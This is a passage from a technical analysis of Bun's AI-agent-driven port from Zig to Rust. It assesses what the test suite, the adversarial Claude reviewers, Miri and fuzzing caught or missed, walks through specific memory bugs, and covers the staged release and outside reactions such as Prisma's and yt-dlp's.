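
### From zero failures to a failure rate

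With so many passing assertions, one might hope to put a number on the port's reliability. There is a standard formula for trials that all succeed. Suppose that each use of a program fails with probability p and that someone tries it n times, independently. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

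If the true failure rate were higher than that, a clean result would happen less than one time in twenty. The bound for Bun depends heavily on what counts as a trial. These are the figures for Debian:

| Unit | n | Upper bound, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | 1,386,826 | 2.2 per million |
| Test | 60,624 | 49 per million |
| Test file | 4,174 | 719 per million |

The same clean run supports a bound of 2 in a million or one more than 300 times as high, depending on what is counted. Tests are a better unit than assertions, because the 23 or so assertions in a test share the same set-up and mostly succeed or fail together. A loop that checks one function on 1,000 similar values adds 1,000 assertions to the count but perhaps only as much evidence as one or two independent checks. Tests are not independent either, since thousands of them use the same parser and file-reading code.

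A second problem remains whichever unit one chooses. The formula gives a failure rate for the kind of use that the trials come from. To learn how often Bun fails for its users, one would have to draw trials at random from what users do with it, whereas Bun's developers wrote the tests for other reasons. This could bias the result in either direction. Tests contain many odd cases that caused trouble in the past, so everyday use may well be easier than the average test. But the suite has no project with 300,000 long file names, and for anyone who had one, the failure rate was close to 100%.

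The worst problem is that Claude kept changing the code until the tests passed, so the passing result cannot be used to estimate how many faults remain, even if no agent gamed a test. Suppose a port starts with 1,000 faults, of which the tests can detect 900. The workflows fix those 900, the suite passes, and 100 faults remain. If the port had started with 50,000 undetectable faults instead of 100, the workflows would have stopped at the same point.

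Held-out tests would have made a real estimate of the failure rate possible. Sumner could have set aside a random tenth of the test files, about 417, kept them from the agents, and run them once at the end. If all of them had passed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for files of this kind would have been 3/417, or about 0.7%. That is far higher than 2 per million, but it would have been a meaningful estimate. It would still have described the kind of use in Bun's tests, not how people use Bun. The team could have done this only once, because the held-out files would have become ordinary tests as soon as someone used them for repairs.

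The clean run shows only that the Rust version does what some 60,000 tests require, across all of Bun's main features and on six platforms. This is still useful evidence, because a serious mistake in a common operation would very likely have made many of those tests fail, as happened in the first CI run.

### Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley created Zig and has followed Bun's use of it for years. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks how the test suite can catch the faults in a million lines of unreviewed Rust if it could not catch the bugs in the Zig code.

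Sumner named two safeguards besides the tests and wrote that a change of this size was bound to cause some regressions. His article also contains evidence that the tests miss bugs. It lists thirteen bugs that the team had to fix in the last Zig version, and it says the Rust version fixes 128 more that users can reproduce in that Zig version. All of these bugs were in the Zig code while Bun's team was running the suite on every commit. Many are memory faults, the kind of bug that a translation from Zig to Rust is also most likely to introduce. An audit of the compiled program during the port found some.

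The best reply is that a port only has to behave like the original, which is a more modest goal than being free of bugs. If the Zig version leaks memory in some situation and the Rust version leaks the same amount, users are no worse off, and passing was the correct test result. On this view, the old bugs are not evidence against the suite, because its purpose during the port was to detect differences.

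This answers part of the objection by explaining why bugs that predate the port should not count against it. But the suite does not thoroughly test whether the two versions behave the same either. It checks only the cases somebody wrote down, and outside those cases the versions can differ without any test failing. All four regressions described above are differences of this sort. A real test of sameness would be differential testing against the Zig version, and michaellady found no such step in the workflow that ran the suite.

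Another reply may be better. Bun's team ran the tests on every change, so the bugs left in the Zig version were ones the tests had missed. The same would be true of a suite that catches 99% of all mistakes. The surviving bugs prove that the suite misses some mistakes, but they cannot show what fraction, because nobody counted the ones it caught.

This reply raises a problem for the port, however. The Zig code had grown over five years, so its developers had time to find and fix bugs the tests missed. The port added a million lines at once, and even a very good test suite lets many mistakes through in that much new code. As a made-up example, if the translation introduced 10,000 mistakes, tests that caught 99% of them would leave 100, and tests that caught 90% would leave 1,000.

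As AkitaOnRails points out, Rust's compiler rejects many mistakes itself, so the tests had fewer kinds of fault to catch than they had in Zig. This does not help with code inside the roughly 13,000 unsafe blocks, and it would not have prevented any of the four regressions.

Kelley is right that the suite alone could not justify merging the port. But his argument doesn't show that the suite was weak, and the 972 failing files in the first CI run suggest that it was fairly strong. Settling the question would require measuring what share of new mistakes the tests catch, and there are ways to do that.

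### Coverage and mutation testing

The simplest measure is coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run at least once during the tests. Sumner gives no coverage figure for Bun. Coverage would have been useful mainly for listing the code that no test reaches. The team could have made this list from the Zig version before the port began, since the tests were the same. The tests could not check the translation of any code on the list, so a person with limited time could have started reading there. The list might also have helped with finding code that the port left out entirely. Coverage of the Rust version cannot show a missing step, because there is no line to mark as untested.

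High coverage is much less informative than low coverage, because a coverage report only records that a line ran, and a test can run a line without checking what it does. The line that converts UTF-16 text could have run thousands of times in the tests, always with an even number of bytes. The `pretty` function runs whenever Bun prints coloured text. Both were wrong, but a coverage report could have marked them as tested.

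Mutation testing addresses this weakness. A tool makes a small deliberate mistake in the program, such as changing a number, deleting a call or turning "less than" into "less than or equal", and then runs the tests. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught the mistake. If they all pass, the altered program, or mutant, has survived, and the developers have found a specific change that their tests don't detect. The tool repeats this with many mutants, and the share that the tests catch estimates the missing number in the argument with Kelley.

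Mutation testing also avoids the circularity of the clean run, as long as the mutants are not used for repairs. If a tool picked 1,000 mutations of Bun at random and the tests caught 900, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, give or take about two percentage points. The team could also have done this with the Zig version before spending any money on the port.

In effect, each of the 19 regressions was a mutant that survived. Two of the four described above resemble standard mutations: the placeholder changed a number, and the `debug_assert!` fault deleted a call. A tool that made either change in the Zig code would probably have reported that no test failed. The other two are less typical. No ordinary tool would replace the markers after inserting the text instead of before, so an estimate based on simple mutations may overstate how many of a language model's translation mistakes the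 tests would catch.

Computing time is another obstacle, because each mutant needs its own run of the tests and Bun's suite is so large that CI splits it into 60 parts on Linux. Coverage data can reduce the work by letting the tool run only the tests that reach each mutant's altered line. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program, so no test could catch them and someone has to sort them out. Still, the results can be sobering, as they were when Hassnain planted bugs to check the study's own tests.

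Bun's team later did something similar on a small scale. In a pull request with 73 changes that make Bun more robust, Sumner included tests for 55 of them. The team checked that each test fails on the released version of Bun and passes on the new one. This rules out a common problem with tests written after a fix, which is that they would have passed without it. The check does not cover the rest of the suite or the 18 changes that have no test.

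Since the merge, the team has also been running a fuzzer on all of Bun's parsers around the clock, using coverage to guide it towards code that earlier inputs did not reach. According to Sumner, the fuzzer had led to about 15 pull requests with fixes after 100 billion runs. He does not say how many of those bugs came from the port and how many were already in the Zig version.

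## The Bun port: what the adversarial reviewers caught and missed

Sumner's second reason for merging the port was adversarial review. He writes that two separate instances of Claude reviewed every line of the first drafts. The reviewers and the tests both missed the 19 known regressions, but the reviewers caught faults that could have caused crashes in Bun that are very hard to trace.

### One author, two reviewers and a fixer

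A group usually had one author, two or more reviewers and one fixer. Each was a separate Claude with its own context window, the text available to a model in one session. The author's window contained the Zig original, the porting plan and the reasoning it had produced while writing. The reviewers got the diff and instructions to find what was wrong with it.

Sumner withholds the author's reasoning from reviewers because someone who has written code wants to merge it, which is also why companies don't let programmers approve their own changes. He says that Claude behaves the same way. Withholding the reasoning probably also helps in a simpler way, because a model's output depends on the text in its context window. A reviewer that has just read a page of arguments for why some memory stays valid is likely to agree, whereas a reviewer without them has to work out the answer again. Withholding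 the reasoning doesn't help with mistakes that come from the model itself, because if Claude tends to get some fact about Rust wrong, its reviewers may get it wrong too.

Sumner's account is slightly inconsistent about what the reviewers saw. He says they got the diff "and nothing else", but the reviewers in the trial run compared each Rust file with its Zig original and with the porting guide. They must have had access to those files, so probably only the reasoning was withheld. The number of reviewers is also uncertain. Based on the workflow files, michaellady reports only one reviewer per file in the first translation phase and two in several later phases.

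In those later phases, two reviewers voted on each suspected logic error and a third agent broke ties. Its instructions included "Default confirmed=false unless you verify against .zig". For example, if one reviewer reports that a Rust function skips the last item of a list and the other disagrees, the third agent has to open the Zig file and confirm that the original handles the last item. If it can't, the workflow drops the report and leaves the code unchanged.

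michaellady calls this rule default-deny and thinks it biased the system towards finding more bugs. For these votes it must have done the opposite, since the workflow threw out doubtful bug reports. That is defensible in a port. A model under orders to assume that code is wrong will report some faults that don't exist, and each unnecessary repair could spoil a correct translation. The cost is that subtle faults, which reviewers are most likely to disagree about, had to meet the highest standard of proof.

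Some other rules did favour rejecting code. One phase failed automatically if an agent switched off a module that an earlier phase had switched on. In the last phase, reviewers had to block any change that leaked memory or caused undefined behaviour.

### A pipe that Rust freed too early

Sumner shows one of the caught bugs in code. It was in the part of Bun that starts other programs and exchanges data with them through pipes. Shortened, the code looked like this:

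```rust
match stdio {
    StdioResult::Buffer(mut pipe) => {
        pipe.close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)
    }   // Rust frees the pipe's memory here
    // other cases
}
```

The variable `pipe` is a `Box`, so Rust frees its memory when the variable goes out of scope. The `close` call goes to libuv, a C library for input and output, and the trouble comes from the order of events:

1. libuv notes that it should close the pipe, keeps the pipe's address and returns immediately.
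2. The block ends, so Rust frees the memory.
3. A moment later, libuv uses the address to finish closing the pipe, although the memory is no longer valid.
4. libuv calls `on_pipe_close`, which frees the same memory a second time.

Freeing memory twice can damage the records that the program keeps of its memory, and the crash may come much later in unrelated code. The repair changed one line:

```rust
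Box::leak(pipe).close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)
```

`Box::leak` turns off the automatic cleanup for this piece of memory. `on_pipe_close` frees the memory once libuv has finished with it, so nothing leaks.

The same lines would have been correct in Zig, which frees nothing automatically. Automatic cleanup was a main reason for moving to Rust, but here it caused the bug. The Rust compiler accepted the code because it can't detect that a C library has kept the address. Tests might have passed too, since freed memory often keeps its old contents for a while. A reviewer could find the bug by checking what frees the pipe and when, but this requires knowledge of how libuv closes pipes.

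Sumner says the reviewers caught many bugs before the merge and that each commit he cites credits the review in its title. He doesn't say how many bugs they caught or how many false alarms they raised, so their success rate is unknown.

Agents also searched for whole classes of bugs. One internal audit, which michaellady reproduces, lists 26 structural differences between the Zig and Rust versions and rates four as high-risk. Several concern reference counts, which track how many parts of a program are using an object so that the last one to finish can free it. Bun's Zig function `toJS` transferred the caller's reference to JavaScript, while the Rust version, `to_js`, added a new one. Code that Claude translated word for word therefore left an extra reference after each call.

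As a result, a program that started other programs could leak an open file each time it accessed their input, and eventually reach its limit on open files. michaellady found that the merged code contained fixes for this and one other high-risk fault, but did not check the remaining two in detail.

### How an exclusive reference produces a stale value

The most thorough search concerned exclusive references, which the porting guide prescribed for methods that JavaScript can call. The method below is simplified from one in Bun's web server. It adds one to the object's reference count before running the user's JavaScript, so that the object can't be freed while that code runs, and subtracts one afterwards.

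```rust
fn on_timeout(&mut self) {
    self.ref_count += 1;
    run_callback();              // runs the user's JavaScript
    self.ref_count -= 1;
    if self.ref_count == 0 { self.free(); }
}
```

The `&mut` makes `self` an exclusive reference. Rust passes the promise of exclusivity on to its optimiser, LLVM, as a label called `noalias`, and the optimiser can then simplify the method:

1. `run_callback` does not receive `self` or any pointer made from it, so by the promise it cannot change `ref_count`.
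2. Adding one and later subtracting one cancel out, so the final count must equal the first.
3. The program can therefore keep the first count in a processor register and write it back at the end, without reading the object again.

The compiled method behaves as if someone had written this:

```rust
let n = self.ref_count;
self.ref_count = n + 1;
run_callback();
self.ref_count = n;              // does not read the count again
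if n == 0 { self.free(); }
```

But in Bun the promise is false, because the user's JavaScript can call back into the same object. Suppose one part of the program is using the object at the start, and the callback adds another:

| Step | Correct count | Count in the compiled program |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| The method adds one | 2 | 2 |
| JavaScript adds one | 3 | 3 |
| The method subtracts one | 2 | 1 |

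Two parts of the program now use the object, but the count is 1. When the first finishes, Bun frees memory that the second is still using. If the callback had removed a reference instead of adding one, the count would have been too high and Bun would never have freed the object.

An ordinary Zig pointer is not guaranteed to be exclusive unless the programmer marks it `noalias`. A Zig compiler must therefore allow for the callback changing the object, and the compiled program reads the count again. The port kept the logic of such methods but added a guarantee of exclusivity that the Zig code lacked. A reviewer who compared the Rust with the Zig and the guide had little reason to object, because the steps matched and the guide called for exclusive references.

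### From 277 suspects to 23 faults

After this fault turned up in a method called `cork`, agents searched the whole codebase for the same pattern and found 277 candidates. A round of adversarial review, with two votes on each candidate, reduced the list to 73. The agents then compiled an optimised build and examined the machine code for those 73. They counted a fault as confirmed if the program loaded a field before a call and used the same copy after it.

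| Result for the 73 methods | Number |
|---|---|
| The program uses a stale value | 23 |
| The program happens to read the value again | 46 |
| No machine code to examine | 4 |

Machine code is better evidence than a reviewer's opinion, because anyone can check whether the second load is there. For one method, the agents also compiled a small reproduction with the `noalias` label switched off, which confirmed the cause.

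The other 46 methods break the same Rust rule, but nearby code happens to make the program read the value again. In some, for example, a later call receives a pointer to part of the object. According to the audit, any of these methods could develop a real fault if the compiler optimised the code differently. A compiler upgrade might cause this even if Bun's code stayed the same.

The numbers in the audit are mostly consistent. The three results add up to 73, and the eight groups of confirmed faults add up to 23. But a companion document lists all 73 methods under a heading for methods that are not currently miscompiled, including the 23 that are. The audit also attributes the four unresolved cases to missing Windows builds, although its own table lists one of them as code that nothing calls.

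The total of 23 depends slightly on how one counts. Two entries rest on the same machine code, because the compiler had copied one method into the other, and counting them as one would give 22. The audit also confirmed the fault in a copy inside a third method, `abort`, but didn't give it an entry. Counting that copy separately would give 24.

The quick fix passed a pointer to the object through `black_box`, a Rust function whose behaviour the optimiser has to treat as unknown, so the optimiser can no longer assume that the object stays the same during the callback. The audit calls this a stopgap and recommends shared references, which became the default in the generated code.

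michaellady reports that the port fixed 22 of the 23 faults and missed `handle_reading`, which processes incoming encrypted data. After each callback, this method checks whether the callback has closed the connection. The compiler had removed the effect of those checks by reusing an old copy of the connection's status.

The evidence for "22 of 23" is incomplete. michaellady's results cover only ten of the methods by name: nine with a repair, and `handle_reading` without one. According to an internal note, the `black_box` repair covers all 23, which cannot be right if `handle_reading` was missed. michaellady also checked only the source code of the merged version, not its machine code. The file had changed by then, and `handle_reading` had moved from line 826 to line 964. The compiled program may therefore no longer use the stale value, although the method breaks Rust's rule either way.

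### PathString

On 16 May, two days after the merge, a GitHub issue about the port reached Hacker News. Abhay's KB's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) names the function at fault as `PathString::init`, which prepares a piece of text for use as a file path. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes the reporter's demonstration, which amounts to three steps:

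```rust
let path = PathString::init(&text);  // keeps only the address
drop(text);                          // frees the text
path.slice();                        // returns a reference to freed memory
```

The Rust compiler normally rejects a program like this, because it tracks how long the memory behind each reference lasts and `path` outlives `text`. But `init` discarded that information and kept only a bare address. The `slice` method then used an unsafe block to make a new reference from the address, so the compiler could not detect the error.

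The reporter ran the demonstration in Miri, an interpreter that executes Rust programs and reports undefined behaviour. The error, quoted by ndiddy in *Rust codebase fails Miri checks with dangling reference UB*, was a "dangling reference", a reference to memory the program no longer holds.

Rust programmers call a function unsound if code without any unsafe block can cause undefined behaviour by calling it. `PathString::init` was unsound, but the published summaries of the issue do not show Bun itself using a path after freeing its text. The missing safeguard may never have caused a crash, but this kind of safeguard was the reason for choosing Rust. Random Chaos goes too far in saying that the port was already "shipping" such failures, since the stable release was still written in Zig.

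Sumner does not explain why the reviewers let the function through, but a likely reason is that they were comparing the Rust with the Zig. Zig does not track how long memory lasts, so a Rust version that discards this information is a faithful translation. Someone reviewing `PathString` as new Rust code would have asked whether any caller could misuse it, and a few lines of the code are enough to show that one could.

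The proposed repair marks `init` as unsafe. The program's behavior stays the same, but callers now have to write an unsafe block and take responsibility for keeping the text alive.

The next day's changelog, *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026), records a new command that runs the tests for selected parts of Bun in Miri. The same change fixed a serious aliasing bug in HiveArray, a container Bun uses to recycle objects. Another fix that day was to the code for reading UTF-16 files, which had treated memory allocated for single bytes as if it were allocated for two-byte units. According to Sumner, Miri was checking a growing part of the code in CI by July.

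According to the Rust project's documentation, Miri can only check whether one particular run of a program causes undefined behaviour, and cannot prove code sound. It also can't run most C or C++ code, so Bun's team had to start with parts written purely in Rust. Many of the methods with stale values call into the JavaScript engine or other C and C++ libraries, so Miri largely can't check them.

### Security findings and faulty repairs

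Also within two days of the merge, Bun's team merged a pull request that addressed 36 security findings. It describes them as reachable, meaning that someone using or attacking Bun could trigger them. michaellady sorts them as follows:

| Type | Findings |
|---|---|
| Crash on untrusted input | 13 |
| Authentication or injection | 10 |
| Memory safety | 8 |
| Denial of service | 3 |
| Permissions | 2 |

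Nobody has published how many of these came from the port. A faithful translation would keep a weak authentication check from the Zig code, and a reviewer looking for differences would be right to pass it. Some of the crashes may be an improvement, because Rust stops the program in situations where the Zig builds for macOS and Linux would have read or written the wrong memory. The memory-safety findings are the most likely to be translation faults, but the old Zig code had many memory bugs too.

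The pull request also says that its authors dropped three automatically applied fixes because they were wrong:

- A fix for a leak in the encryption code freed memory that was still in use.
- A fix for the YAML parser put short-lived data in a place reserved for data that lasts as long as the program.
- A fix for unpacking archives added a check that had no effect, so an archive could still write files outside its target folder.

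A repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. The leak would have wasted memory, while the attempted fix could have crashed the program or exposed it to attack.

michaellady describes the three as part of the 36 and says that a human caught them. Neither claim is certain. The three carry the numbers 61, 68 and 104, so they come from a longer list, and the pull request, as michaellady quotes it, does not say who noticed the mistakes. Whoever it was, a second look at the repairs was worthwhile.

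By July, the team had completed 11 rounds of review with Claude Code Security, an AI security reviewer from Anthropic. Sumner says they addressed the findings but doesn't say how many each round produced. A steady decline would have suggested that few faults detectable by this method remained.

### Why the number of unsafe blocks says little

The Bun (2026) audit found 13,365 unsafe blocks with a simple text search. Two classifiers independently sorted the most common kinds, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements by looking at the code. The audit relied on estimates for the less common kinds. It concludes that about 9,300 blocks could become safe code and about 4,000 will have to stay unsafe.

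Bun needs many unsafe blocks because it is built around a JavaScript engine written in C++, and Rust requires an unsafe block for nearly every call to C or C++. According to Sumner, 78% of Bun's blocks are a single line, such as one call into a C library. Critics have used the number of blocks as a measure of danger. michaellady counted 10,394 in the merged code and compares them with about 1,500 in Tokio, a widely used Rust library for network programs, but Tokio is written almost entirely in Rust. The count also can't show whether the port made Bun less safe, because the old version was written in Zig, which has no unsafe blocks.

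The count also misses faults outside the unsafe blocks. The unsafe block in `PathString` was one line long, but the mistake was in `init`, which accepted any text without requiring the caller to keep it alive. A method can also use a stale value without containing an unsafe block, because the second reference to the object comes from somewhere else.

Trying to lower the number of unsafe blocks can make the code less sound. The proposed repair to `PathString` would add an unsafe block at each call to `init`. Moving several blocks into a function that only looks safe would lower the count, but might introduce the same kind of unsoundness as in `PathString`. The audit therefore counts a block as fixed only if safe code can no longer cause undefined behaviour in a release build. The first of its eight proposed steps is to repair the unsound functions, which by its estimate will leave the count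 unchanged.

Sumner's figure for July was only about 3% lower than the audit's. Over the same weeks, the team completed its 11 rounds of security review and started using Miri, but the count reflects hardly any of that work. A list of functions known to be unsound would be more informative, and the audit's raw data includes one, with a claimed way to trigger each fault.

### What people read

No person formally approved the pull request on GitHub, according to michaellady. CodeRabbit, an automated reviewer, left 89 comments that called for action, and a Claude reviewer left dozens more. Sumner then merged the port himself.

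He did review it, by checking the AI reviewers' work, including whether they enforced the porting guide and the ownership table, and by reading what he calls "a lot of the code" in both languages. He does not say how much he read. If he had done nothing but read for eight hours a day at 400 lines an hour, he would have read 35,200 lines in eleven days, about 3.5% of the added lines, but he spent most of that time watching the workflows.

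Checking the reviewers' reports shows only whether the faults they found were real. To find the faults they missed, someone has to read code they approved. Sumner's own reading could do this, but he published no record of the faults he found in a random sample of approved files. A record from 100 such files would have let him estimate how many faults remained in the others.

Human reviewers would probably have been most useful checking the lists that the agents had already made. michaellady thinks that one human review limited to the audit's findings would probably have caught `handle_reading`. This seems right, since checking 23 named methods against a prescribed repair would take a few hours. Such a review would not have prevented the faults, though. Sumner had read the porting guide before the translation began, and he too failed to catch the rule about exclusive references.

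## The Bun port: from merge to stable release

The merge put the Rust code into Bun's main branch, but most users kept running the Zig version for another three months. Sumner writes that at the time of the merge he was confident enough to commit to the rewrite, but not yet to release it. He then released it in stages, to small groups before everyone else. Real users do things that no test covers, and in a staged release a fault reaches fewer of them at first.

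| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Bun 1.3.14, the last Zig version |
| 14 May | Merge of the port, which canary builds then include |
| 17 June | Claude Code 2.1.181, the first version to run on the port |
| 20 August | Bun 1.4.0, the first stable Rust version |
| 4 September | Bun 1.4.1 |
| 5 September | Bun 1.4.2 |
| 10 October | Bun 1.4.3 |

The port took eleven days, and the stages before the stable release took another 98. This caution left anyone who avoided canary builds without a new version for 100 days, and so without fixes for whichever of the 36 security findings were already in the Zig code.

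### Claude Code as a test

When Sumner counted the 19 regressions on 8 July, Claude Code had been running on the port for three weeks. He reports that its median startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

Willison (2026) checked this from outside by searching the text inside the Claude Code program on a Mac. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files and the version number Bun 1.4.0, although the newest public release was still 1.3.14.

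This is good evidence against common crashes, because Anthropic would have noticed if its programming agent, Claude Code, had started failing on many machines. But the agent is a single application and probably never uses large parts of Bun, such as the development server for web pages. Anthropic also took a smaller risk than an outside company would have, since it could have returned to the Zig version in its next update. Sumner published the startup times but no crash rates from before and after the switch, which would have been more useful.

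### Prisma's test

Prisma, an outside company that makes database tools, sells Prisma Compute, a service that runs customers' programs on Bun. Its article, *We put Bun's Rust rewrite in production on Prisma Compute*, describes two failures in Bun 1.3 that did not occur on the Rust version.

One was a memory leak. A short script repeatedly reads the same object from S3, a file storage service, and forces a garbage collection after each read. The script keeps none of the data, so its memory use should stay level. It ran on both versions in a Linux container with 1 GiB of memory, and the threshold for a leak was 900 MiB.

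| Run | Bun 1.3.14 (Zig) | Canary build (Rust) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Passed 900 MiB near iteration 96 | Stayed below 900 MiB |
| Long | Grew until the system killed the container | Peaked near 118 MiB in 4,096 iterations |

The old version's memory use grew by up to 9.4 MiB per read, which would have added up to about 37 GiB over the long run. Even if all of the Rust version's 118 MiB were leaked, that would be less than 30 KiB per read.

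The canary build was version 1.3.14-canary.1. Willison found that Bun's team changed the version number in the code to 1.4.0 on 17 May, so the build probably dates from the first three days after the merge. That left little time to fix the leak separately, so Rust's automatic cleanup may well have removed it.

Other leaks took more work. In Bun 1.3.14, each call to the bundler, which combines source files, leaked about 3 MB. Sumner's team found this leak by improving its leak detector. After 2,000 builds of the same project, the Zig version used 6,745 MB and the Rust version 609 MB.

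Prisma's other failure involved database connections. Prisma Compute pauses idle programs and resumes them when traffic returns, but their connections may be dead by then. Bun 1.3 still treated the dead connections as live, so new queries waited forever without an error. The Rust version recovered in Prisma's tests, but Prisma doesn't provide the test script or the number of attempts.

It also doesn't explain the improvement, which is surprising in a port. Overlooking a dead connection is normally a logic error, and a faithful translation would copy it. Either someone fixed the problem at around the same time, or the port changed the behaviour by accident. If the change was accidental, it helped Prisma, but similar changes elsewhere could do harm.

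Both results provide little evidence about whether the port introduced new faults. Prisma compared the versions on two things it already knew were broken in the old one, so the new version could hardly do worse. To find new faults, Prisma needed to test things that used to work. Bun 1.4.0 later turned out to have a folder-deletion fault that affected Prisma's database client.

Prisma claims only that the specific failures it kept hitting went away, and says that the unsafe code still needs auditing. It also had a commercial interest in the port, because otherwise it would have had to launch on a stable version with known faults or maintain a private copy of Bun. It launched its public beta on a canary build, and the service became generally available in August.

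### Fuzzing and comparison with the Zig version

The parser fuzzer was already running ten days after the merge. When it finds a problem, it reduces the input to a small example, Claude writes a fix, and Sumner reviews it (*Bun now fuzzes every language parser 24/7 and routes repros to Claude*, Sumner, 2026). By July, the fuzzer had led to about 15 pull requests, or one for every six or seven billion runs.

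The low yield suggests that the parsers rarely crash. But a fuzzer like this usually can't check whether a parser's output is correct, and none of the four regressions described earlier was in a parser it covers. Over the same eight weeks, the team completed its 11 rounds of AI security review, about one every five days.

The release notes for version 1.4, by jarred and colleagues, mention another check, which was apparently missing before the merge. A Claude Code session continuously compares the output of canary builds with that of Bun 1.3.14 and Node.js, the older JavaScript runtime that Bun is meant to replace. This is differential testing with two references, and the pattern of differences gives a clue to the cause:

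| Canary compared with Bun 1.3.14 | Canary compared with Node.js | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | New fault, from the port or from later work |
| Same | Different | Old fault or missing feature |
| Different | Same | Old fault, now fixed |

The notes do not include the number of differences this comparison found. It would have been easiest to interpret right after the port, when the Zig and Rust versions were supposed to behave the same. By August the team had changed many things on purpose, so someone had to decide whether each difference was intended.

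### Which later fixes repair the port

The release notes for version 1.4 list more than 2,900 fixed issues, but that total covers everything since version 1.3.0, so it includes fixes from the later Zig releases. The 128 fixes that Sumner counted in July are all for old bugs. Only the 19 regressions are certain to have been caused by the port.

A few other entries may also describe bugs that the port introduced. One fix removes a stray `<r>`, the colour marker that caused the `pretty` regression, from error messages about package installation. The cause may be the same, although the Zig version could have had such a bug too. In another entry, Bun's cryptographic random functions draw from the intended generator "again", so an unspecified earlier change must have replaced it.

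*Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) is more helpful because it labels 15 of its 202 fixed issues as regressions introduced in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and some downloads could be cut off before the end.

None of these entries lists the port as a cause, and 1.4.0 had many changes from 1.3.14 besides the new language. Ordinary development had continued from the start. *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a summary of the 41 commits in the week of the merge, lists changes to web requests and YAML output alongside work on the port.

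At least one of the 15 regressions has a different cause. A JavaScript array can contain itself. When converting such an array to text, Bun 1.3.14 treated the inner copy as empty, whereas 1.4.0 stopped with an error. The 1.4 notes attribute this change to JavaScriptCore, Bun's JavaScript engine, which was not part of the port. The new behaviour followed the language standard but broke part of three.js, a graphics library, so the next release restored the old behaviour.

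In another regression, Bun on Macs could no longer find some addresses on private networks. The team had rewritten that lookup to use fewer threads, and this change is a more likely cause than the translation.

Bun's team could settle the remaining 13 cases by running each failing example on the last Zig build before the merge and the first Rust build after it. If the example works on the Zig build but fails on the Rust build, the port caused the fault. If it works on both, a later change caused it.

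Ordinary work also causes regressions, as later releases show. Bun 1.4.2 came out a day after 1.4.1 and fixed two, one of which 1.4.1 had introduced, according to *Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026). In that one, the bundler could give a variable a name that was already taken, so programs using the web framework Elysia failed to load. Fifteen regressions may therefore be normal for a release as large as 1.4.0. A count from an earlier large release, written in Zig, would help to judge this.

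By October the team was relying more on comparing a port's output with the original's. Version 1.4.3 fixed 166 issues and added a type checker, ported from one Microsoft wrote in Go, that finds mistakes in TypeScript programs before they run. Sumner (2026) writes in *Bun v1.4.3* that the checker passes all 51,210 checks in TypeScript's conformance suite, but that conformance tests aren't enough for a program this complex. The team therefore deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and compared the new checker's error messages with those of TypeScript's own checker. Each error had to match in file, line, column and error code. Misconfigured projects are a good choice because they produce many errors, including kinds that a working project would never trigger.

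### Distrust without a bug report

yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, can use Bun to run JavaScript. Six days after the merge, it announced that it would support no Bun version newer than 1.3.14, because that was the last one built from the Zig code. The announcement, yt-dlp's *Bun support is now limited and deprecated* (2026), also reserves the right to drop Bun completely. It objects that Bun's development now seems fully "vibe-coded", a term for letting AI write software without much human scrutiny, and expects "a future headache that we'd prefer to avoid".

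The announcement also raised the oldest supported version to 1.2.11 because of a known security problem. Vanek writes in *yt-dlp's maintainer says Bun is now 'fully vibe-coded'. Support is officially deprecated* that earlier versions ignored yt-dlp's lockfile, a list that fixes the exact versions of the packages a program uses. The upper limit is based on a prediction about how much trouble Bun will cause, made three months before there was a stable Rust version to test.

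yt-dlp's decision is therefore not evidence that the port is faulty, but it may still have been sensible. The maintainers could not check a million lines themselves, and they support other JavaScript runtimes. Continued support could have meant a lot of work if they were right about Bun, and they lost only one of several options if they were wrong. However, users who stay on Bun 1.3.14 keep at least 128 bugs that the Rust version fixes, and Sumner plans no further Zig releases.

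Version 1.4, which Willison called "long awaited", may have been delayed because the port was in worse shape than its passing tests suggested. But the team also used the time to work on new features and compatibility with Node.js, so the length of the delay alone doesn't show whether fixing the port or this other work took longer.

A more practical worry is whether people can review changes as fast as AI proposes them. GitHub numbers bug reports and pull requests in a single sequence. Sumner's link for the hot-reloading regression has the number 30678, and the notes for version 1.4 cite numbers above 37700, so people and AI agents must have opened at least 7,000 reports and pull requests in about three months, or more than 70 a day. The numbers do not show how many were written by AI or are still open.

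The notes for 1.4.1 thank only seven contributors, and one, robobun, is apparently a bot. A person can read most of these changes in full, unlike the port, but a small team can still fall behind when there are thousands of them. A backlog would delay fixes and might lead reviewers to approve changes too quickly, but it would not mean that the code already in Bun is wrong.

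## Claude's C compiler and Ladybird's JavaScript engine: checking against a working original

Bun's team apparently didn't start systematically comparing the Rust version with the Zig version until after the merge. Two projects from February 2026 tested new code against an existing program while AI agents were still writing it. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude write a C compiler and used GCC, a long-established compiler, to find the new compiler's mistakes. Andreas Kling, who founded the Ladybird web browser, used AI agents to port part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust and required the port to produce exactly the same output as the original.

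### A compiler from sixteen agents

A compiler turns source code into machine code. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes asking 16 Claude agents to write one in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents worked for two weeks without internet access and could use only Rust's standard library. They produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

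That is about 20 cents a line, compared with 16 cents for Bun. Claude produced about 1,400 output tokens for each line of the compiler, twice as many as for Bun. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different models, but translating a program leaves less to work out than writing one from scratch.

Each agent had its own copy of the code, which avoided the collisions that Bun's agents had at first. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git made the second choose another. No agent was in charge. Whenever a session ended, a loop started a new one, in which the agent usually took on the next obvious problem.

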